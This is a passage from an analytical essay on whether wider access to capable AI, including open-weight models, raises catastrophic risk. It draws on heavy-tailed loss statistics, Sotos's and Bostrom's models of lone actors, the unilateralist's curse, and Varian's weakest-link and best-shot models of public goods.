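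For nuclear accidents, even a heavy-tailed power law may understate the worst cases. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fitted a power law with an index of 0.55 to accident costs above $20 million, but found that a second, heavier tail, with an index of 0.4 and starting at about $1.1 billion, described the largest accidents better. Events too large for the curve that fits the rest are called "dragon kings". *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, including Fukushima, with an expected cost of $170 billion. The attack on New York, by contrast, lay within the range of the ordinary curve.

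| Harm | Data | Method | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (deaths) | 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, 1968–2007 | Maximum likelihood | 1.4 |
| Terrorism (deaths) | Second database, attacks with 39 or more deaths, 1970–2007 | Maximum likelihood | 1.9 |
| Bank operational losses (cost) | Eight business lines | Published estimates in Chen and Wang's review | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber (cost) | Two earlier studies | Published estimates in Chen and Wang's review | 0.6 to 0.7 |
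| Cyber (cost) | About 21 largest losses in one database | Hill estimator | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.8) |
| Pandemics (deaths) | About 25 epidemics with over 200,000 deaths, since 429 BC | Generalized Pareto fit with a population limit | 0.6 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Interstate wars (battle deaths) | 51 largest wars, 1823–2003 | Maximum likelihood | 0.53 |
| Nuclear accidents (cost) | 64, 31 or 13 largest events | Pareto tail plot | 0.49, 0.76 or 0.57 |

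Different rows are relevant to different fears about AI. Bank operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes and system failures, are probably the closest match for errors by AI agents in ordinary business. Six of the eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were clearly below it. Wars start with decisions by governments, so they are weak evidence about the effects of giving a model to individuals. Terrorism is the closest match for deliberate violence by small groups. It is also the most favourable case for the aggregation argument, although averages still converge slowly at an index of 1.4.

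### Losses from AI so far

Insurers need loss data, but they have very little for AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases its loss sizes on scenarios because no systematic claims history for AI agents exists yet. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes the same gap for catastrophes and suggests borrowing figures from cloud outages and similar events. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found one new problem for insurability, the failure of a model that many insured firms share.

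*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) makes the fullest attempt to find a trend in public incidents. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%. This supports those who expect people and systems to become safer with experience, but usage grew fast enough that total incidents still rose. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

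Trout and colleagues also argue, under the heading "Signs of Thickening Tails", that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. In 2022 the best-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over fabricated claims in its AI search results that had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful death suits followed, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

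Larger record losses do not necessarily mean a heavier tail. The largest loss scales as n^(1/α), so if the number of incidents grows fourfold and α stays at 1.4, it should be about 2.7 times as large. The reported increase is much greater, but it comes from comparing a few prominent cases. Companies also began using AI for more valuable work over the same period, which would make losses generally larger without changing α. Trout and colleagues do not estimate a tail index and say only that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the largest risks. Their lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

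Some theorists expect heavy tails for structural reasons. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system with a fluctuating parameter, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks. The system is stable and produces no losses until the parameter passes a critical value, when it jumps to a different state in which damage can be very large. Under suitable assumptions, the losses have approximately a Pareto tail. This is a toy model that isn't based on data, and the heavy tail depends on how the parameter fluctuates as well as on the threshold. But if AI risk works this way, years without serious losses would be little evidence of how large the first serious loss would be.

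The record of past incidents also leaves out kinds of events that have not happened yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An estimate based on observed catastrophes alone gives the others a probability of zero. The paper calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

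They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios, that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that the process be repeated. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological attack on Atlanta. The procedure can correct for missing categories, but the probabilities are still expert judgements. Its mathematical model also assumes that every category has a finite mean loss, which is doubtful for several of the harms in the table.

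### How wider access could change the risk

The expected number of losses above a catastrophic size x is

n(θ/x)^α

where n is now the number of incidents that cause at least the minimum loss θ. Wider access could raise this number through more attempts (a larger n), a larger scale of harm (a larger θ) or a heavier tail (a smaller α). Take 1,000 incidents that each kill at least ten people, close to the number in the terrorism record, with α at 1.4. The expected number that kill more than 10,000 people, or 1,000 times θ, is 0.063.

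Doubling the number of incidents doubles this to 0.13. Doubling the harm from every incident multiplies the original figure by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, to give 0.17. Lowering α from 1.4 to 1.2 multiplies it by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, to give 0.25. Unlike the other two effects, the effect of a heavier tail grows with the size of the catastrophe. The same fall in α makes losses above a million times θ about 16 times as frequent. Conversely, if AI helped defenders enough to raise α from 1.4 to 1.6, losses above 1,000 times θ would become a quarter as common.

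The terrorism forecasts depend heavily on the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would be on the scale of New York's in 2001. Their three curves gave 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

For AI, there is some evidence that attempts have increased. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each targeted many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, more people can now carry out a serious attack. The fourfold rise in Trout and colleagues' incident index also suggests more attempts, although the index counts ordinary failures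 as well as deliberate misuse.

The same cases are weaker evidence that AI makes attacks larger. Anthropic assesses "uplift", the extra harm that AI makes possible, by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Another broke into a single software provider and extracted data belonging to some 200 of its customers. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says that they are not typical, so we can't tell from them how much the usual incident has grown. No one knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI, either. The cases also involve a hosted model, so they are evidence about access to capable AI in general. Any extra effect of open weights would have to come from removing the host's control.

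A heavier tail is still conjecture, though theories of terrorism suggest how it could happen. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) describes two explanations for the power law. In one, a plot's potential severity grows exponentially as its planners work on it, while police and other setbacks stop more and more plots before they are carried out. In a simple version, severity after a planning time t is e^(κt), and the chance that a plot survives that long is e^(−λt). The chance that an attack exceeds severity x is then x^(−λ/κ), so the tail index α is λ/κ. AI that helped plots grow 17% faster, without changing how quickly they fail, would lower α from 1.4 to 1.2, while AI that helped the police stop plots sooner would raise it.

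The other explanation implies less sensitivity. It is a model in which terrorist cells merge and break up at random, and an attack's severity is proportional to the size of the cell. The model predicts a tail index of 1.5, close to the observed value, regardless of how cells break up. If AI made every cell member twice as dangerous, attacks would be twice as severe but the index would stay the same. Clauset and Wiegel note that nobody has systematically tested the model's assumptions about how terrorist groups behave.

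The index could also fall because the mix of attacks changes. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but are so rare at every size that they contributed little to the historical risk. If access to AI made these attacks somewhat more common, the overall tail would become heavier even if the tail for each type of attack did not.

Such a change will take a long time to detect from incident data. Distinguishing an index of 1.4 from one of 1.2 by two standard errors takes about 340 severe incidents before the change and another 340 after it. The terrorism record contains 994 severe incidents over forty years.

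## When one actor is enough

The additivity premise fails when the harm depends on the most extreme actor. If one person starts a pandemic, the restraint of everyone else who could have started one does not lower the death toll. A larger group tends to have a more extreme member, who may want a catastrophe or may mean well and misjudge the consequences.

### Many people who are each unlikely to act

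Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled the danger with two numbers. E is the number of people who could use biotechnology to set off a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Civilisation survives the year only if all E people refrain. If they act independently, the probability of that is (1 − P)^E, and the probability of surviving y years is

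(1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which this probability falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is almost equal to P, so

median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

Using PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, Sotos put E at about 180,000 people. If P is one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe is 1.8% a year and the median survival time is roughly 39 years. If P is one in a billion, the median is roughly 3,900 years. Sotos concluded that the median would be decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. With E at 180,000, that range corresponds to a P between about one in ten million and one in a hundred million. Nobody has measured P, and an error in it changes the median by the same factor.

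In the example of the 10,000 drivers, having more drivers made the average loss more predictable, whereas here doubling E halves the median survival time. The overall risk can also be high even when nearly everyone behaves well. With P at one in ten million, each person has a one in 250,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over forty years, but the chance that somebody does is 51%.

Sotos offered the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations despite the many places they could arise. In the model, half of all civilisations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10^24 survives eighty. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had earlier proposed a starker version in which every species that reaches the space age almost immediately uses its computers to decode its own genetic chemistry, then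 dies out when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. The lack of any sign of aliens has many other possible explanations, so it is weak evidence for either account.

### Variation and uncertainty in P

People differ in how dangerous they are, and Sotos remarks that spreading P around its mean lowers survival. This is true when P varies between actors. If two people each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, it is 80%. But the effect is tiny when the probabilities are small. Even if one person carried the entire yearly risk of 1.8%, the chance of surviving the year would fall only from 98.22% to 98.20%.

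Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. If P is known to be one in ten million, the chance of surviving a century is 17%. Now suppose P is equally likely to be one in a billion or 199 in a billion, which has the same mean. The chance of surviving the century is 98% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the expected chance is about 50%. All the improvement comes from the possibility that P is only one in a billion.

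This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people who are unsure of a small probability rarely know its mean. They are more likely to have a central guess that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. If the guess is one in a hundred million, the chance of surviving a century is 84%. If the truth is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, the expected chance drops to 57%, because the higher rate reduces the chance of survival by more than the lower rate increases it.

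### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a few common household materials had been enough. Banning the research would have failed, because other scientists would have found the same thing, and nobody could have removed the materials from circulation. Even in his more hopeful version of the story, many cities are destroyed.

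One person could not destroy civilisation in this scenario, since moving hundreds of bombs into hundreds of cities would still be very difficult. But Bostrom argues that hundreds of people would want to destroy a city. He appeals to the law of large numbers, which the insurer also relies on. If a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity, a large enough population will reliably contain many who do. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice the "apocalyptic residual".

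He hypothesises that if technological progress continues, it will eventually reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or as a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

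The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could instead produce a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Groups with the motive have existed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

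Bostrom also thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not yet exist, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required is between half the present residual and all of it. That gap is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of the range of possible numbers if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5% if it covers six.

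In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving E doubles the median survival time. The two results are compatible. With a yearly risk of 1.8%, halving E cuts the risk over one year almost in half, but over a thousand years catastrophe is more than 99.9% likely either way. Keeping a dangerous capability in fewer hands therefore gives people more time, and how much that helps depends on how they use it. Bostrom makes a similar point about technologies that at first require special equipment and training. In those early years, screening the staff of a few laboratories could reduce the risk meaningfully, and others could use the time to prepare.

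Restricting access does not help with every danger Bostrom describes. A few powerful states might have strong incentives to strike first, as the Cold War powers would have had if neither could protect its missiles from a surprise attack. Millions of people might also each do slight damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Bostrom's general remedy, intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, would bring its own dangers.

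### The bioterrorism record

People who want to commit mass murder rarely have the skill to do it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), observes that most bioterrorists are very bad at bioterrorism. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist events, the median incident without state involvement killed no one, and the list omits plotters whom police caught before they released anything. Alexander adds that most of the classic agents do not scale to mass casualties.

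The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Biohacker* draws a less comforting lesson from some of the same history. It treats cases like that of a Texas actress, who pleaded guilty in December 2013 to sending toxic letters, as proof that a lack of technical knowledge does not stop people from deploying these weapons. Both readings can be right, because sending someone a toxin is far easier than killing thousands of people with it.

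The concern is the worst attempt, and a median of zero describes only the typical one. In a heavy-tailed record, such as that of past epidemics, the median is far below the average. A record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that P is tiny. If 180,000 people had been capable of causing one for the past ten years, and P were one in ten million, there would still have been an 84% chance of no catastrophe.

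The scarcity of skill is better evidence, but only while skill stays scarce. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the rate is exactly one in a million and specialists are no different from anyone else, a group of 180,000 specialists would contain 0.18 such people on average, with about a one in six chance of containing any. The world's 8 billion people would include about 8,000. A technology that gave everyone a specialist's abilities would therefore remove most of the protection that comes from few people having both the motive and the skill.

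People disagree about how far AI does this, since laboratory work takes equipment and practice as well as knowledge. Alexander expects AI to make small attacks more common before it makes very large ones possible, which would give governments some warning. In the model, a capable AI raises E. A host's safeguards can lower P again, but only while the weights stay unpublished.

Defence can also reduce E. A vaccine or an early-detection system that stops an outbreak reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. So would one of Bostrom's suggestions, which is to have a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting customers own the machines. Sotos's formula assumes that E and P stay constant, and the outlook changes a great deal if they do not. If the yearly risk starts at 1.8% and falls by 5% each year, all the future risks add up to 0.018/0.05,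 or 0.36, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.36), about 70%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, that chance is 17%. If it grows by 5% a year because the technology keeps getting easier to use, the median survival time is about 22 years, compared with 39 at a constant risk.

The direction of change is therefore crucial, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that things are getting worse. His *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responds to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson had heard many people in the technology world warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he had never seen a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared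 weapons by a standard index of lethality and found that assault rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the trend as obvious. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because the need for a large team helped keep heavy weapons out of reach. Anthropic judged that some recent cyber campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which suggests that software can now replace part of such a team. Cost is also less of a barrier for software, which people can copy for free. Neither point shows that a small group can now kill more people than before, and the kind of series Hanson asked for would still be valuable.

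### Five judges of a harmful step

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even a group of people who all want the best for everyone will take harmful steps too often if any one of them can act alone. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose any of five people can take a step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, whose value to the world is V. None of them knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V is −1, the step is harmful, and each person will take it only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five refrain is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so there is about a 58% chance that at least one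 acts.

If the judges followed a majority vote, at least three would have to make an error greater than 1, which has only a 3% chance of happening. If they averaged their estimates, the average would have a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, and a 1% chance of being positive. The table extends the calculation to one judge and to 21 judges.

| Number of judges | Any one may act | Majority vote | Average of all estimates |
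|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| 21 | 97% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate moves further above it. With five judges, the highest estimate of an action whose true value is −1 is on average +0.16. The same people with the same information therefore become almost infallible or almost certain to do harm, depending on the rule that turns their judgements into action.

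The value of independence also depends on the decision rule. If the five judges always made the same errors, the harmful step would go ahead 16% of the time under any of the three rules. Making their errors independent lowers this to 3% when the majority decides and raises it to 58% when anyone can act. Advocates of distribution are right that a variety of independent views is valuable, but only where something combines the views before anyone acts.

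Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He had at most a couple of dozen shipped from England in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and they became a national pest. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It is less clear whether publishing it did harm.

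The decision to publish a model's weights can have the same structure. Suppose five companies have comparable models, and each would want to withhold a model that was dangerous on balance. If each judges the danger separately, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. Adding a sixth company, even a careful one, makes a harmful release more likely. Once the weights are public, everyone who has them and considers a risky use is in a similar position, and there may be millions of such people.

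The curse can also work in reverse: when any one actor can block something that would benefit everyone, the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. A rule that let any one company veto the release of any model would reduce harmful releases but also block too many useful ones.

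### How people behave when they can act alone

The five judges are naive, because each acts on any positive estimate without considering what the others might know. Real people could be more careful. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games that members of the public played for money. In every experiment, any member of the group could impose an event on all the others, and members shared a goal but had different information.

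People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from imposing events that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed too often. Fear of responsibility had a substantial effect when only a few people could impose and they knew that the stakes were high.

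One of the games shows how large the error can get. A reward is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. In a larger group, a sensible player should require a more reliable hint before choosing B, because more people might have received a misleading one.

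Baldava (2025), in *Unilateralist*, simulated this game and fitted simple formulas to data from Lewis and colleagues. In groups of three playing for one cent, people demanded about 76% reliability on average, close to the game-theoretic recommendation of 75%. In groups of forty they demanded about 77%, although the recommendation was 96%. Raising the prize to a dollar added only about four percentage points.

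If all forty members used a 77% threshold for acting, the group would open the wrong box about 90% of the time when the reward was in A, compared with about 5% at a 96% threshold. People seem to be about as cautious as they should be in a very small group, but no more cautious when the group grows. This is encouraging if three or four laboratories control a decision, provided that each understands the stakes, but it gives little reason to expect enough restraint from thousands of model holders who do not know how many others there are.

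### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good who could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to follow it. Members of the group can share their information and reasoning, although this may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or if the information itself is what they fear releasing. Members can also hold a vote, imagine how a vote would go, or defer to existing laws and institutions. Even letting the tallest member decide would work tolerably well, cutting the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 16% in the example of the five judges.

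Members can also correct for the curse privately, as experienced bidders do at auctions. The winner of an auction is usually the person who most overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder offers less than their own estimate. Members can likewise hold off unless their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the values of possible steps are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are the same size. They calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1.

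*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how far this private correction can go. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper should notice that the decision matters only if nobody else publishes it. In that case, the others presumably all think it is harmful. Suppose there are five researchers, each right 75% of the time, and a paper is as likely to be good as bad. If one thinks the paper is good and the other four think it is bad, the probability that it is good is only 1/(1 + 3³), or about 4%, so the one who thinks it is good should stay silent.

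But if everyone stays silent for this reason, no one can infer from that silence what the others think, so each researcher should go back to trusting their own opinion. The stable solution is for each researcher who likes the paper to publish it with some probability, which is about 15% when there are 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time.

This helps, but much less than talking does. If the paper is harmful, 15 naive researchers will publish it 99% of the time and 15 perfectly rational ones 43% of the time. The rational ones will also fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time. A majority vote gets either kind of paper wrong only 2% of the time. The post's conclusion that rational people are "not so cursed" is correct, since their error rate no longer approaches 100% as the group grows. But 43% is still a high chance of publishing a harmful paper, and the result requires every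 member to do game theory that most people never attempt.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting a vote to those able to act could skew it, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. The step may also affect millions of people who have no vote, and a participant might vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. National laws do not solve the problem if several countries can act, since the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to permit the step. A government that restricts the release of open-weight models faces this difficulty if companies elsewhere can release similar ones.

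### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that many people in history were right to act without permission. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. The post argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so adding a principle of conformity would slow progress in most fields. It makes an exception for areas like weapons technology, where it says the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of the problem.

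Bostrom and colleagues had raised much of this themselves. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and admit that the principle would probably have ruled out the leak. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also argue that the curse may have done good on balance in the past, when other pressures made people too obedient, but could still be a problem today in fields that reward originality.

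Some of the examples do not fit the model. The curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about the facts, while Schindler and Tubman were resisting authorities whose goals they rejected. Petrov's refusal to pass on a warning was closer to a veto, and it mattered because a nuclear launch needed several people to cooperate. His case is a good argument for requiring many people's consent before anyone can do something catastrophic.

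The example of the five judges gives a rough idea of how good the record of unilateral action would have to be. If a step is worth +1 instead of −1, it almost always goes ahead when anyone may act, but a majority blocks it 3% of the time. Letting anyone act therefore allows 3 more of every 100 good steps, but also 55 more of every 100 harmful ones. It does better than majority rule only if good steps outnumber equally large harmful ones by about 18 to 1. That may well be true of inventions and scientific ideas, since most bad ones fail. It is much harder to believe when a single harmful step could outweigh all the good ones.

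Societies grant rights to act alone where the possible harm is small. *Against Multilateralism* (2019), an essay in defence of unilateral action, cites the Scandinavian freedom to roam. Anyone who does not disturb the natural environment may walk across other people's land without asking, because one more walker can do so little damage.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions usually limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, even though rivals may have rejected it, because the later stages exist to find such problems. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and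 he thought that future AI would fit all three categories. Unlike a drug company, which can abandon a compound that fails a trial, a developer cannot withdraw a model's published weights after discovering a danger, so any test meant to stop the release has to come first.

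## Protections that depend on everyone, on the weakest or on the best

Giving a capability to more people adds defenders as well as attackers. Under the additivity premise, defenders' efforts add up, so each new defender makes everyone a little safer. Some protections work this way. Others are only as good as the worst effort, and still others need only one success, after which further attempts add nothing. More participants can therefore raise protection, leave it unchanged or lower it.

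Economists study such protections as public goods, which everyone receives and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Since people benefit whether or not they contribute, they are tempted to free ride, or leave the work to others.

### Hirshleifer's island

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If x₁, …, xₙ are the individual efforts and X is the protection that everyone receives, the three rules are:

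- Total effort: X = x₁ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, a story that *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) retells. Each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the whole island floods if the weakest dike breaks. If nine landowners build dikes three metres high and the tenth builds a one-metre dike, the island has one metre of protection. Adding another landowner with another stretch of coast cannot raise that protection and could lower it. The best-shot rule applies when one success matters overwhelmingly and anyone might achieve it, as in a search for a cure.

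Hirshleifer concluded that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule. A landowner who skimps on a dike floods their own house, and no neighbour can compensate. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Free riding is worst under the best-shot rule, because everyone can hope that somebody else will make the winning effort.

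### Who does the work

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works is P(X), which rises with X but with diminishing returns. The agent's expected payoff is

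vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ

An agent whose effort determines X adds effort until the benefit of another unit, vᵢP′(X), equals its cost, cᵢ.

Let P(X) = 1 − e^(−X). An agent working alone then stops when the chance of failure has fallen to cᵢ/vᵢ. Suppose two firms each value a working system at 1, and effort costs 0.1 per unit for firm A and 0.3 for firm B. A is willing to work until the chance of failure is 10%, and B until it is 30%.

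Under total effort, A makes all the effort and the system is 90% reliable. B contributes nothing because it would tolerate a higher risk than this. The outcome is the same under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, B stops at 70% reliability, and any further effort by A achieves nothing. Varian found that, in general, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines reliability under total effort and best shot, while the agent with the lowest ratio determines it under weakest link.

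Seventy per cent is also the highest level the firms will reach voluntarily under the weakest-link rule. Any lower level is stable too if both firms choose it, because neither gains by exceeding the other. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

A planner who counted the benefits to both firms would want more protection. Under total effort, the planner would have A work until reliability reached 95%. Under weakest link, both firms must work on every improvement, so the ideal is only 80%. Varian showed that the ideal is always lower under weakest link for this reason. Under total effort, however, the agent who cares most about the system ends up doing the work, even if another agent could do it more cheaply.

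### Adding agents who differ

When costs vary between agents, the lowest cost is likely to be lower in a larger group, and the highest cost is likely to be higher. Varian concluded that adding agents makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link.

Suppose every agent values a working system at 1 and has a cost drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5. The lowest of n costs averages 0.5/(n + 1) and the highest averages 0.5n/(n + 1). If the agents settle on the best available equilibrium, the formula for P above gives the following average reliability.

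| Number of agents | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% |
| 20 | 98% | 52% |

If the agents are identical, neither column changes as more are added. When everyone has a cost of 0.25, reliability can be 75% with one agent or twenty, because the smallest of twenty equal efforts is no lower than the smallest of two. Varian showed that this is also the ideal level under weakest link. Under total effort, the ideal rises as more people benefit, to almost 99% with twenty agents, but voluntary effort stays the same. The weakest-link column therefore falls because agents differ, and adding agents matters only because it makes extreme differences more likely.

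AI developers differ greatly in money, skill and attitude to risk, so Varian's result for identical agents gives little reassurance in their case. But it does suggest that bringing the weakest participants closer to the rest would help.

### Five developers and twenty

A group of identical agents can still become less safe as it grows if each agent can fail separately. Varian's model has a single probability of failure for the whole system. Suppose instead that each developer holds a dangerous model and keeps it secure with probability 95%, independently of the others. The probability that all of them succeed is 0.95^5, or 77%, with five developers and 0.95^20, or 36%, with twenty, even though each tries equally hard. To keep the overall probability at 77%, each of the twenty would have to succeed 98.7% of the time, which means cutting its risk of failure to about a quarter of the original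 5%.

Finding a defence follows the best-shot rule, so more developers help. If each has a 10% chance of finding one that everybody needs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with five developers and 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, with twenty. Going from five developers to twenty roughly halves the chance that every model stays secure and doubles the chance that somebody finds the defence.

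These two changes do not cancel, because a leak and a missing defence can do very different amounts of damage. The gain in discovery also assumes that the fifteen new developers bring new research. If all twenty shared the budget of the original five, and a quarter of the money gave each developer a quarter of the original chance of success, each would have a 2.5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 40%, about the same as before. Advocates of wide access can reasonably reply that small teams with different ideas achieve more than one would expect from their budgets. That argument supports variety in research, but only for tasks where one success is enough.

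### An attacker who responds

So far this section has assumed a fixed threat, but attackers adapt to defences. Varian briefly sketched a contest in which reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The defender pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system works, while the attacker pays d per unit and gains w if it fails. Varian concluded that if c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

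This bears on the offence–defence balance, which compares the harm caused by an added unit of attacker capability with the harm prevented by an equal unit of defender capability. If AI halves the cost of effort for both sides, the defender's ratio of cost to stakes (c/v) and the attacker's (d/w) both halve, so lowering the cost for everyone does not by itself favour defenders. The stakes also matter, because a hospital that counts only its own losses has a smaller v than the society that depends on it, and may defend itself too little.

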